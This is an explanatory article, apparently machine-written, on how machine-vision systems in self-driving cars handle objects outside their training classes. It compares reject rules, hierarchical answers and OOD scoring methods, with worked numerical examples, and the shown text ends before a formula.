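# Unknown objects in machine vision: rejecting the input or still estimating its size and position

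## What a vision system does with an object it was not trained on

Machine vision systems use cameras, laser scanners and interpreting software to describe the surroundings of a machine, such as a self-driving car, delivery drone or household robot. In most current systems, people mark the objects in a large set of images or laser scans and assign each one a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a neural network is trained to reproduce those marks on new data. The list of classes can be very short. Wong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving*, used a driving dataset with four: vehicle, pedestrian, motorbike and road. They labelled 15,829 separate objects outside those classes in the 1,500 scenarios reserved for validation and testing, more than ten per scenario.

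A vision system on a real road routinely meets objects outside its training classes, and its designers must choose how it responds. It can decline to give its normal answer, or it can still report what it can measure, such as the object's position, size and motion. This choice still matters in practice. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes even the best self-driving systems as showing signs of brittleness in unusual road conditions.

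A car travelling at a constant 15 m/s (54 km/h) will reach an object 30 m ahead in its lane in two seconds. The object is 1.2 m tall and of a kind that never occurred in training. Hard braking at 7 m/s² takes about 16 m, which leaves 14 m, or roughly 0.9 seconds, for the software to detect the object and decide what to do. Gentler braking at 4 m/s² takes about 28 m, which leaves the software about an eighth of a second.

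### From sensor data to a steering command

A conventional driving system passes information through a chain of modules. *Re-thinking perception and motion-forecasting for next-generation autonomy* (2023), by the self-driving software developer Waabi, describes a detector that finds objects in the sensor data, a tracker that links the detections over time, and a module that forecasts where each object will go. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the later stages in a delivery drone, where a planning module chooses a course and low-level controllers drive the propellers. It contrasts the drone with household robot arms controlled end to end by one network, which turns observations directly into movements. An end-to-end design has no intermediate list of objects, so the choice between rejecting an object and describing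 it is clearest in modular systems.

For the object at 30 m, the first step is detection, which determines whether a patch of the image or a cluster of laser points contains an object. Classification gives the object a name from the list. Location gives it a position, a size and a heading, usually as a three-dimensional box.

A single network commonly classifies an object and estimates its position, size and angle at the same time. The detection part of Wong and colleagues' network treats the scene as a grid viewed from above. For every cell and every known class of object, it outputs seven numbers: a confidence, two offsets to the object's centre, a width, a length, and two numbers that encode the angle. The software then discards every candidate whose confidence falls below a threshold. *Detecting What Matters* (Taha, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division, with one output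 that finds object centres class by class and others that estimate the dimensions and rotation of the box. Because the class and the measurements are separate outputs, either can be wrong while the other is right. But a detector of this kind reports the measurements only if at least one known class reaches the confidence threshold.

The tracker compares successive frames. A car travelling at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m between frames a tenth of a second apart, so an object whose distance drops from 30 m to 28.5 m is standing still. Tracking gets harder when an object's label changes from frame to frame, as it did before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The system then predicts each object's path over the next few seconds and picks a manoeuvre that avoids the predicted positions. This choice also depends on the label, because a system that stopped for every object would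 be safe in one sense but nearly useless in traffic. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an emergency braking system that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle.

### Why a fixed list forces a listed answer

A standard classifier with K classes computes a raw score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

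p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one across the trained classes, which leaves no probability for "something else". Suppose the classes are car, pedestrian and cyclist, and the raw scores are 4, 1 and 0. Softmax gives "car" a probability of 94%. Now suppose the object resembles none of the classes, so the scores are −6, −9 and −10. Softmax still gives "car" 94%, because the result depends only on the differences between the scores, not on how low they all are.

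Neural networks can be very confident about inputs unlike anything they were trained on. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the digit it picked was 91%. They also found that, although any single value can be misleading, confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Much later work on scoring inputs starts from that tendency.

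Unlike a pure classifier, an object detector can return nothing for an object. Many detectors score each class separately, so every score can be low at once. The detector then outputs no box, and downstream modules treat the area as empty road.

### Ignored, misnamed or flagged

The object at 30 m can therefore be missing from the scene description that the car's planner receives, even though the camera and laser still register it. Training may encourage this. A sofa that nobody labelled in the training images counts as background, and Wong and colleagues warn that a detector may learn to suppress such objects.

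A detector may mislabel an object it was not trained on with high confidence. Taha and colleagues describe a car that drives into a heavy metal object in the middle of the lane because its software mistakes the object for a piece of trash. The harm from a wrong label depends on the manoeuvre that follows. The planner would probably still brake for a horse-drawn carriage labelled "car".

The remaining outcome is that the system flags the object as unknown. A designer can build this flag into the output. In the task that *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* (2024) defines, an algorithm must assign every laser point either to one of K known classes or to an extra "unknown" class, and then group the unknown points into separate objects. A car could then avoid, for example, an unattended stroller of a type it was not trained on. A simpler method is to screen an ordinary detector's results.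 *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026), a recent driving design, treats low-confidence detections as potentially unknown objects and sets the confidence threshold to balance its success on familiar and unfamiliar ones. The flag in that design signals that perception may be unreliable and that more reasoning could help, but it does not steer the car. Because this kind of screening examines only the boxes that the detector produced, it misses objects that the detector ignored. It also misses unknown objects that the detector labeled wrongly with high confidence.

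### Terms and measures

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the training data. Sinha and colleagues note that the term has no agreed precise definition and that its meaning varies with the application. In driving, an OOD input is usually an unknown object, meaning one whose class was absent from training. A known object belongs to one of the training classes.

The data can differ from training in two ways that call for different responses. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relation between an input x and its class y, P(y | x), stays the same. Sinha and colleagues' drone, trained on daytime images and then flown at night, is an example. In a semantic shift, new classes appear, such as a sofa lying on the road. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes,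 and a sofa on an unlit road at night is a large shift on both. Engineers generally want the model to recognize a car in fog, since "car" is one of its classes, but none of its classes is correct for a sofa. (Ferreira and colleagues use "semantic shift" differently, for familiar classes with unusual attributes or in unusual situations, such as an overturned truck, and call new classes "novelty".) OOD also does not mean dangerous, because, as Ferreira and colleagues stress, some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones lead to serious errors.

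A model rejects an input, or abstains, when it withholds its normal answer. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier, which should reject a user's selfie instead of labeling it as a dish. In their driving example, the system should issue an alert and hand control to the human driver.

Coarse attributes are properties that a system can report without naming the object: position, size, speed, or a broad category such as "animal". They provide much of the information a planner needs. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, argue that an object's importance for safety depends on its velocity, orientation, distance and size, and on the damage a collision could cause. Of these, only the potential damage depends heavily on what the object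 is. Class-agnostic detection finds and outlines objects without classifying them, so it supplies only position and size.

Tests of rejection often report two numbers, both calculated from a strangeness score that the system gives each object. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown object scores as stranger than a randomly chosen known one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of unknown objects that the system accepts as known when its threshold accepts 95% of the known ones.

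Suppose 20 known objects have strangeness scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and four unknown objects have scores of 12.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. The unknown objects score higher than 12, 18, 20 and 20 of the known ones respectively. That is 70 of the 80 possible pairs of an unknown and a known object, so the AUROC is 0.875. Accepting 95% of the known objects, or 19 of the 20, requires a threshold just above 19. Two of the four unknown objects fall below it, so FPR95 is 50%. On the rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel offer, and themselves call debatable, an AUROC between 0.8 and 0.9 is "good", but at this threshold half the unknown objects would still reach the planner labelled as known ones.

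Published FPR95 values need careful reading because papers compute the measure in two opposite ways, often without explanation, as *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found. Some count the unknown objects that are accepted as known, as above; *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) is a current example. Others set the threshold to flag 95% of the unknown objects and count the known objects that are wrongly flagged. In the small example, the second method requires flagging all four unknown objects and gives 40%, because eight known objects score above 12.5.

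### The case for rejecting and the case for estimating

Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor of computer science at Oregon State University, argued for rejection in an interview with Creighton (2018), in *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World*. The usual way of training a classifier, he argues, assumes that the world contains only, say, a thousand kinds of object, so the classifier assigns anything new to one of those thousand. He wants the system to score how anomalous each object is and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The system would then take a safety action chosen in advance. A car, for example, might slow down and pull off the road. Ferreira and colleagues also argue for caution, because a model has no correct answer to return for an object from a new class, so the recovery should not depend on getting a better prediction from the model.

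Dietterich notes that nobody has labelled examples of every unknown object from which to set the threshold for rejecting an input, and that stopping a car is sometimes the wrong response, such as when the unidentified object is snow covering an icy road and other cars are close behind. He generally advises removing energy from the system, which for a car mostly means slowing down.

Wong and colleagues begin the opposing case with a story about a human driver on the way to the zoo. He saw a small black creature ahead, too far off to identify, so he checked over his shoulder, signalled and changed lanes. His daughter told him afterwards that it was a raccoon. To change lanes, he had needed to know only that something was there and roughly where it was. The idea predates deep learning's dominance of the field. Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) proposed in *Describing Objects by their Attributes*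 that a system should call an unfamiliar thing "hairy and four-legged" and not just "unknown". Farhadi, Endres and Hoiem (2010) applied the idea to driving in *Attribute-Centric Recognition for Cross-category Generalization*, where they argued that an automated vehicle needs to recognise a horse as an animal and predict its movement even if it has never seen one.

The 2010 work also tested the idea by training a system on 19 categories of animals and vehicles, then having it search images that contained both those categories and nine new ones. With 10 to 20 candidate boxes per image, it found 85% of the familiar objects and roughly 70% of the unfamiliar ones. This is encouraging, but the new objects were also animals and vehicles, and they shared legs or wheels with the training set, which a sofa would not.

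Taha and colleagues go further and drop object names. Their detector learns to classify objects as harmful if they overlap a zone ahead of the car and harmless if they don't. The depth of the zone in metres is twice the car's speed in m/s plus a minimum safe distance. At 15 m/s the zone extends at least 30 m, so the object in the scenario counts as harmful. An empty cardboard box of the same size would also count as harmful, because this version of the rule, which they present as a proof of concept, does not consider what an object is.

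Neither side wants the system to report the unknown object at 30 m as a car. Wong and colleagues give every laser point two labels, one for the object it belongs to and one for its class, so an object can keep its outline when its class is "unknown". The two sides disagree about whether to trust the position and size of an object the system cannot classify. A sceptic can object that the same network often produces both the box and the class, and that a network which learned widths and lengths from vehicles may well give a sofa the proportions of a small car. The other side can reply that some measurements do not depend on the class list. A laser pulse measures the distance to whatever surface it hits, so an error in the class does not change the 30 m.

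## Declining to answer, or giving a less precise answer

In 1970, before deep learning, C. K. Chow gave the standard answer to the question of when a system should withhold a name. He had worked on character-recognition machines in the 1950s.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs d. A classifier gives its most likely class the probability p. If the system answers with that class, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is also 1 − p. Rejecting costs d for certain. It is therefore cheaper to reject when d < 1 − p, which is the same as

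p < 1 − d.

Naming the most probable class has a lower expected loss than naming any other class. Chow's rule is to reject the input when that class's probability is below 1 − d, and otherwise to name the class.

The number d is the harm done by a rejection divided by the harm done by an error. Software that reads medical scans, for example, can pass a difficult one to a radiologist. If a wrong reading does 50 times as much harm as taking up the radiologist's time, d is 0.02 and the software should answer only when it is at least 98% sure. An emergency stop in fast traffic is a much more harmful way to decline, since the cars behind may not stop in time. If engineers judge the stop to be half as bad as acting on a wrong label, d is 0.5 and the car should act on any label with a probability of at least 50%. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that when d is above a certain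 limit, answering every time does less harm than rejecting. With four classes the limit is 0.75, because the highest probability is never below 0.25.

One car may need several values of d, because stopping on an empty road is less dangerous than stopping with a lorry close behind. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the rejection cost as c(x), which can differ from one input to the next.

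The simple rule also treats all errors as equally bad, but in driving some are much worse than others. Suppose the classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to "plastic bag" and 0.05 to "pedestrian", and hitting a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as braking for a bag. If braking for a bag counts as a loss of 1, driving on has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5 and braking has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the car should brake even though the object is probably a bag.

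Chow assumed that the probabilities were known exactly, but in practice a network estimates them. Small errors often do no harm, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example with d = 0.2, where the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performed poorly when the estimates were badly off and proposed a separate threshold for each class. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* calls the rule inappropriate for any confidence score estimated from data.

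### Coverage and selective risk

The costs are also hard to specify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of setting them for an autopilot that can disengage itself. They prefer to choose an acceptable error rate for the answers the system gives, and then see how many inputs it can answer.

This approach needs two quantities. Let f(x) be the classifier's answer, y the true class and ℓ the loss, and let g(x) be 1 when the system answers and 0 when it rejects. Then

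coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / coverage

where E is the average over all inputs. If every error has a loss of 1, selective risk is simply the error rate among the answered inputs.

Suppose a classifier names ten objects with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40, and the names at 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40 are wrong. If it answers every time, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 30%. A threshold of 0.65 leaves seven answers with one error, so coverage is 70% and risk about 14%. A threshold of 0.88 leaves four answers, all correct. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). Risk does not always fall as the threshold rises. A threshold of 0.85 gives a risk of 20%, higher than at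 0.65, because it keeps the wrong answer at 0.85 but drops the correct ones at 0.80 and 0.70.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method finds a threshold that keeps the risk below a chosen target. It takes a trained network and a labelled sample, sorts the sample by the network's highest softmax value, and searches for the lowest threshold that meets the target. A low error count could be luck, so for each threshold the method computes an upper bound b on the true error rate. If the network makes no errors on m answered images, b solves (1 − b)^m = δ, where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 1,000 images and δ = 0.001, b is about 0.7%. (The full method uses a stricter δ at each step, to allow for having tried several thresholds.)

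On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it classified every image. To guarantee an error rate below 1% with 99.9% confidence, it had to reject about 21% of the test images, and its measured error on the rest was 0.92%. On ImageNet, a much larger set with a thousand classes, they could guarantee that the true class was among the network's top five guesses for 98% of the images it accepted, while accepting almost 60% of all images.

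These are good results for familiar classes. However, the guarantee depends on later inputs coming from the same distribution as the labelled sample, and a sofa on the road falls outside that distribution.

### The probability that nobody estimated

A classifier's softmax values answer a conditional question: if this object belongs to one of the known classes, which one is it? Chow's rule needs the unconditional probability, which is

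P(car | x) = P(known class | x) × P(car | x, known class).

If the softmax value for "car" is 0.94 but there is only a 30% chance that the object belongs to any known class, the probability of a car is about 0.28. With d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.80, so the system should reject. The ordinary classifier doesn't estimate the chance that the object belongs to a known class, so it compares 0.94 with the threshold and outputs "car".

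A modest number of unknown objects can break a guarantee on a classifier's error rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 objects are unknown, and the classifier answers for 80% of the known ones, with a 1% error rate on those answers. It then makes about 8 errors in 760 answers. If 30 of the unknown objects also pass the threshold for answering, they all get wrong names. The selective risk, which is the error rate among answered objects, rises to about 38 errors in 790 answers, or 4.8%.

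Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, traced part of the trouble to the shape of the region that a classifier assigns to each class. They studied support vector machines, which separate classes with a plane. Everything on one side of the plane counts as "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training data, so a raccoon that falls on that side becomes a dog. They call the space far from the training examples open space, and define the open-space risk of a recognition function f as

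R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

Here f(x) is 1 where the system accepts the class and 0 elsewhere, O is the accepted part of open space, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples of the class. The ratio is the share of the accepted region that no training data support.

Suppose a system recognises cars by length alone. Its training cars were 3 to 5 m long, and it accepts anything from 3 to 20 m long as a car. The accepted range is 17 m wide and 15 m of it lies beyond the training data, so the open-space risk is 15/17, or 88%. Lowering the upper limit to 6 m would cut the accepted range to 3 m and the risk to one third. Scheirer and colleagues' 1-vs-set machine sets a similar limit in many dimensions by adding a second plane, so that the class occupies a slab instead of half of all space. It then adjusts the two planes to minimise a weighted sum of open-space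 risk and error on the training data. Scheirer and colleagues present their formula for open-space risk as only one possible definition.

Limiting open space helps with unknown objects that look very different from the training classes, but not with those whose measurements fall inside the range of a known class. For example, a 4 m skip passes the length test for a car with either boundary.

### When detection cannot be learned

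The missing probability depends on objects that nobody has collected, which raises the question of whether any algorithm could learn to detect them from known examples alone. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines learnability over a set of possible situations, each pairing a distribution of known objects with a distribution of unknown ones. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on known objects, gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable loss in every situation as its training data grow.

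It is not learnable when the set includes every possible situation. The obstacle is overlap, meaning inputs that could come from either group, such as a distant dark shape that might be a car or a skip. If unknown objects are rare, the best policy is to accept such shapes as cars, and if they are common it is to reject them. The training data contain no unknown objects and so no information about how common they are. Fang and colleagues express this through a condition that any learnable problem must meet for every share α of unknown objects:

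inf R^α = (1 − α) · inf R^in + α · inf R^out.

R^in and R^out are the losses on known and unknown objects, R^α is the loss on the mixture, and "inf" marks the lowest value any available classifier can reach. If one classifier makes no errors on known objects and another, which rejects everything, makes none on unknown ones, the right-hand side is zero. With overlap, no single classifier can do both, so the left-hand side is above zero for a mixture and the condition fails.

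Even without overlap, detection is not learnable in general. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only a finite number of images, but the number is so large that this is little practical help. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) later proved similar limits for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, so switching to a measure that needs no threshold does not avoid the problem.

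The theorems rule out a guarantee against every kind of unknown object, but not against particular kinds. Fang and colleagues found detection learnable for images when the unknown ones differ clearly from the known ones in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) identifies more cases in which detection is learnable. It confirms that a lack of overlap between known and unknown inputs is not enough, because any finite sample fits infinitely many situations. A gap between two training examples might contain a model of car that the sample missed, or a new class. Detection becomes learnable if every unknown input lies more than some fixed distance τ from every known one. The system can then accept only inputs within τ of a training example, which never lets an unknown object through and rejects fewer known ones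 as examples accumulate. The number of examples this will take may be impossible to predict unless the known inputs also occupy a region of limited size.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks happen to have such convenient properties. That is plausible, but a car's designers cannot check τ for objects they have not thought of. They can list the unknown objects they expect to differ from the training classes and test those.

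### Answering with a broader category

Rejecting an input discards information. Suppose the classifier gives the object ahead the probabilities car 0.35, van 0.30, truck 0.25 and deer 0.10, and the designers require a certainty of 0.85. Under Chow's rule, the system rejects the input because the highest probability is only 0.35. But the three kinds of vehicle add up to 0.90, so the system could answer "vehicle", and the planner could still predict that the object will keep to the road and may pull away.

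In *Hedging Your Bets* (2012), Deng, Krause and colleagues developed this idea for large-scale image recognition. Their classifier arranges the classes in a tree, with broad categories above narrow ones, and gives each broad category the sum of the probabilities below it. The user sets a required accuracy, and their algorithm looks for the most specific answers that meet it. *Level Selector Network for Optimizing Accuracy Specificity Trade Offs* (2019) trained a separate network to choose how specific each answer should be.

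Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, combined the class tree with the theory of coverage and risk. Their "climbing" rule starts at the most likely narrow class and moves up the tree until the probability reaches the threshold. In the example, it moves from "car" at 0.35 to "vehicle" at 0.90. In their own medical example, a model assigns 0.33 confidence to each of three malignant types of brain tumour. An ordinary selective classifier rejects the scan, while the climbing rule returns "malignant" at 99%.

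A vague answer should earn less credit than a specific one, or a system could score perfectly by calling everything "object". Goren and colleagues give a category that contains n of the N narrow classes a coverage of

1 − log(n) / log(N).

A single class has a coverage of 1, while the top of the tree has a coverage of 0 and counts as a rejection. In the four-class example, "vehicle" has a coverage of 1 − log 3 / log 4, or about 0.21. Coverage depends on how many classes the answer eliminates, in this case only "deer". It is a poor measure of how useful the answer is for driving, where telling a vehicle from an animal may matter more than telling a car from a van.

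Goren and colleagues tested the climbing rule on 1,115 existing ImageNet classifiers, measuring the area under the risk-coverage curve, where a smaller area is better. Climbing reduced the area by an average of about 15% relative to ordinary rejection. A rival rule, which picks the most specific category that meets the threshold anywhere in the tree, reduced it by about 7%. They suggest that climbing does better because it starts from the narrow class, which the networks were trained to get right. With climbing, raising the threshold can never turn a correct answer into a wrong one, since every category above a correct class is also correct.

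The threshold is set using a calibration sample of 5,000 labelled images. For each image, the method finds the lowest threshold that would have produced a correct answer, then takes the value that suffices for the required share of the sample. At a required accuracy of 95%, average coverage was 0.76, against 0.74 for Deng and colleagues' algorithm. At 99%, it was 0.40 against 0.22.

All of these images belonged to classes the networks were trained on. The experiments show that when a network confuses known classes, a broader answer is better than a refusal. They did not test images that belong to none of those classes. The accuracy guarantee again depends on new inputs resembling the calibration sample.

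### Sets of classes and lists of attributes

A class tree helps only when the likely classes are close together in it. Suppose the probabilities are car 0.50, deer 0.40, van 0.05 and truck 0.05. The system moves up from "car" to "vehicle", which has a probability of only 0.60, and then to the top of the tree, so it rejects the input. Reporting "car or deer", which has a probability of 0.90, would be more useful.

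*A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) describes a less precise answer for automated driving called a credible set, the smallest set of classes whose probabilities add up to at least a required level. In its example, a classifier sees a person pushing a bicycle and assigns probabilities of 0.55 to cyclist, 0.40 to pedestrian and 0.05 to car. The most probable class, cyclist, is wrong, but the 95% credible set contains both cyclist and pedestrian, so it includes the correct class. If the planner then chooses an action that is safe for both, the action will be safe at least 95% of the time.

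Salay and Czarnecki state two conditions for this argument. The probabilities must be calibrated, so that classes given a 40% probability are correct 40% of the time, and some action must be safe for every class in the set. Slowing down suits both a pedestrian and a cyclist, but a set that contains "plastic bag" and "concrete block" may have no such action, so the planner may have to choose between a needless hard stop and a collision. Salay and Czarnecki leave quick recognition of unfamiliar inputs as an unsolved limitation of their design.

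Attributes are more flexible because a system can estimate each one separately. The probabilities of "has wheels", "has legs" and "is furry" need not add up to one, so the system can report a new combination of them, or none. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, tested how well attributes carry over to new classes. They described 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes, such as colour, body shape and habitat, and trained attribute classifiers on 40 of them. The system then sorted photographs of the other ten kinds by matching the predicted attributes to a written list for each kind. It was right about 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

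That is clear evidence of transfer, but the accuracy was too low for a planner to rely on. The test was also easier than real driving in one respect, because people had supplied an attribute list for every new animal in advance. No such list exists for an object nobody foresaw. A system can still report the attributes it detects, as Farhadi and colleagues proposed, but then each one has to be right, because there is no final match against a list to correct errors.

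Farhadi and colleagues noticed in 2009 that a classifier trained to detect one attribute can learn a correlated one instead. Most things with wheels in a training set are also metallic, so a classifier for "wheel" may respond to shiny metal. They addressed this by choosing visual features that distinguish examples within a class, such as cars whose wheels are visible from cars whose wheels are not. Metal doesn't help here because both groups have it. This method requires someone to identify the misleading association first and to have examples that break it.

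### A sofa among the vehicles

Now suppose the object at 30 m is a sofa and the classifier gives car 0.45, van 0.35, truck 0.15 and deer 0.05. With a required certainty of 0.85, Chow's rule rejects the input because 0.45 is too low, which happens to be the right result. The climbing rule moves up to "vehicle", which has a probability of 0.95, and so gives a confident wrong answer where Chow's rule correctly rejects. The 85% credible set is also wrong, since it contains car, van and truck but not sofa.

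A broader category's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the categories within it, so a system that falls back on broader categories for safety will report higher confidence about an unknown object as its answers get vaguer. This is harmless if the category includes the object but a mistake if it doesn't, and the sum doesn't show which case applies. If a sofa in the road is labelled "vehicle", a planner might brake and then wait for it to move. Labelling an unfamiliar animal "vehicle" could do more harm, because the planner would not predict a sideways leap.

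To fix this, the system estimates the chance that the object belongs to any known class and multiplies its class probabilities by that chance before climbing. If the chance is 0.20 for the sofa, the probability of "vehicle" falls from 0.95 to 0.19, and the system climbs to the top of the tree and answers "object". Goren and colleagues' measure gives that answer a coverage of zero because it rules out no classes. Combined with a laser-measured distance of 30 m and a height of 1.2 m, the answer is still enough for a planner to start braking.

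## How rejection methods score an input

To stop a classifier from calling the sofa a vehicle, the system needs some sign of whether the object belongs to any known class. Few rejection methods directly estimate the probability that it does. Most compute a score for how strange the input is and reject the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

Designers usually set the threshold using only known objects. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sorts the scores of n known examples from lowest to highest and puts the threshold at position n × (1 − α), where α is the share of known examples that the designers are willing to reject by mistake. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th score. A car with 20 known objects in view will wrongly reject one of them on average. The number of unknown objects it wrongly accepts depends on how well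 the score separates them from known ones.

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sorts the methods into three groups: scores computed from a trained network, changes to the training, and training with added outliers. Scores from a trained network take the least work to adopt because the network stays unchanged.

### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest score is the highest softmax value, max p_i, and the system rejects the input when this value is low. The classifier already computes the softmax values, so the score adds almost no computation. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for comparing later methods. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes from outside its classes, and the score separated these from familiar photographs with an AUROC of 0.95. Their classifier of handwritten digits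 did worse on printed characters, with an average confidence of 92% and an AUROC of 0.85.

Softmax discards the overall level of the raw scores. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep that level by computing an energy from the raw scores z:

E(x) = −log[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

A high energy means a strange input. Suppose a classifier gives one object the raw scores 8, 2 and 1, and another 3, −3 and −4. The gaps between the scores are the same for both objects, so both have a highest softmax value of about 0.997. Their energies, with the formula's adjustable temperature set to 1, are about −8.0 and −3.0. At a threshold of −5, the system accepts the first object and rejects the second.

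The two measures are closely related, since

log(max p_i) = E(x) + max z_i.

The right-hand side is about −0.003 for both objects, because adding the highest raw score cancels the difference in energy. Liu and colleagues show the same effect with real images. A CIFAR-10 classifier had a confidence of 1.0 on a familiar photograph and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

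The energy score has a theoretical weakness, because the usual training loss does not directly fix its level. Adding the same number to every raw score changes the energy but not the softmax values. Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless tends to push the energy of familiar inputs down. Their results support this on average. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and six other image sets as the unknown data, average FPR95 fell from 51% with softmax to 33% with energy. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six sets.

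### Scores from the network's features

Before a network computes its raw scores, it turns the input into a list of numbers called the feature vector. Inputs of the same class tend to have similar feature vectors, so the training data forms clusters. An input whose feature vector is far from every cluster probably does not belong to any of the training classes.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely a cluster spreads in each direction. They compute the mean feature vector μ_c of every class c, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes the spread within all the classes. For an input with feature vector h, the strangeness score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

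M(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose the cluster for "car" has a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.2 in another, with no correlation between them. An object 2 units from the mean in the wide direction scores (2/2)² = 1. An object 1 unit from the mean in the narrow direction scores (1/0.2)² = 25, so it counts as much stranger even though it is closer to the mean.

The method needs one pass through the training data to find the means and the covariance, and then a little arithmetic per input. Lee and colleagues improved it by slightly changing the input's pixels to raise the confidence score, and by taking a weighted sum of scores from several layers of the network. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown, and with each method accepting 95% of the known images, the softmax baseline detected 32% of the unknown ones, the plain Mahalanobis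 score 55%, and the full version 96%. The pixel change makes the method slower because it requires a further calculation back through the network for every input.

Treating each class as a single bell-shaped cluster is also a strong assumption. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the feature vectors of a trained network and found that no class followed the assumed normal distribution. Their alternative stores the feature vectors of the training images and measures the distance from a new input to the k-th nearest of them:

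r_k(x) = ‖h − h_(k)‖

The method first scales every vector to length 1. For CIFAR-10 it uses the distance to the 50th nearest neighbour, so one odd training image cannot make a strange input look familiar. The method needs memory and search time. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and storing 512 numbers for each takes about 100 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Approximate search software can find neighbours in milliseconds even in far larger collections.

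On the same CIFAR-10 network, the average FPR95 over five unknown image sets was 58% for softmax, 38% for energy, 38% for Mahalanobis and 29% for nearest neighbours. Mahalanobis varied widely, from 6% on iSUN to 84% on Places365. Training the network to pull images of the same class closer together cut the nearest-neighbour average to 11%. This version still accepted 39% of the unknown images when they came from CIFAR-100, a collection of similar small photographs in other classes.

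ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features with raw scores. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most and measures how much of a new feature vector lies outside them. It multiplies the length of that leftover part by a constant to get a value v on the same scale as the raw scores, and then treats v as the raw score of an additional class:

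ViM(x) = exp(v) / [exp(v) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

If the object with raw scores 8, 2 and 1 has v = 7, its strangeness is about 0.27. If the object with raw scores 3, −3 and −4 has v = 9, its strangeness is above 0.99. The system can flag an object either because its features are unusual or because all its raw scores are low. The main added work is a one-time analysis of the training features.

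### Disagreement between networks

Another approach is to train several networks for the same task and compare their outputs. Training should make the outputs similar on familiar inputs, but they can still differ on unfamiliar ones. Researchers call this disagreement epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, as opposed to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input itself.

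A common measure uses the entropy H(p) = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, which is 0 for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split between two classes:

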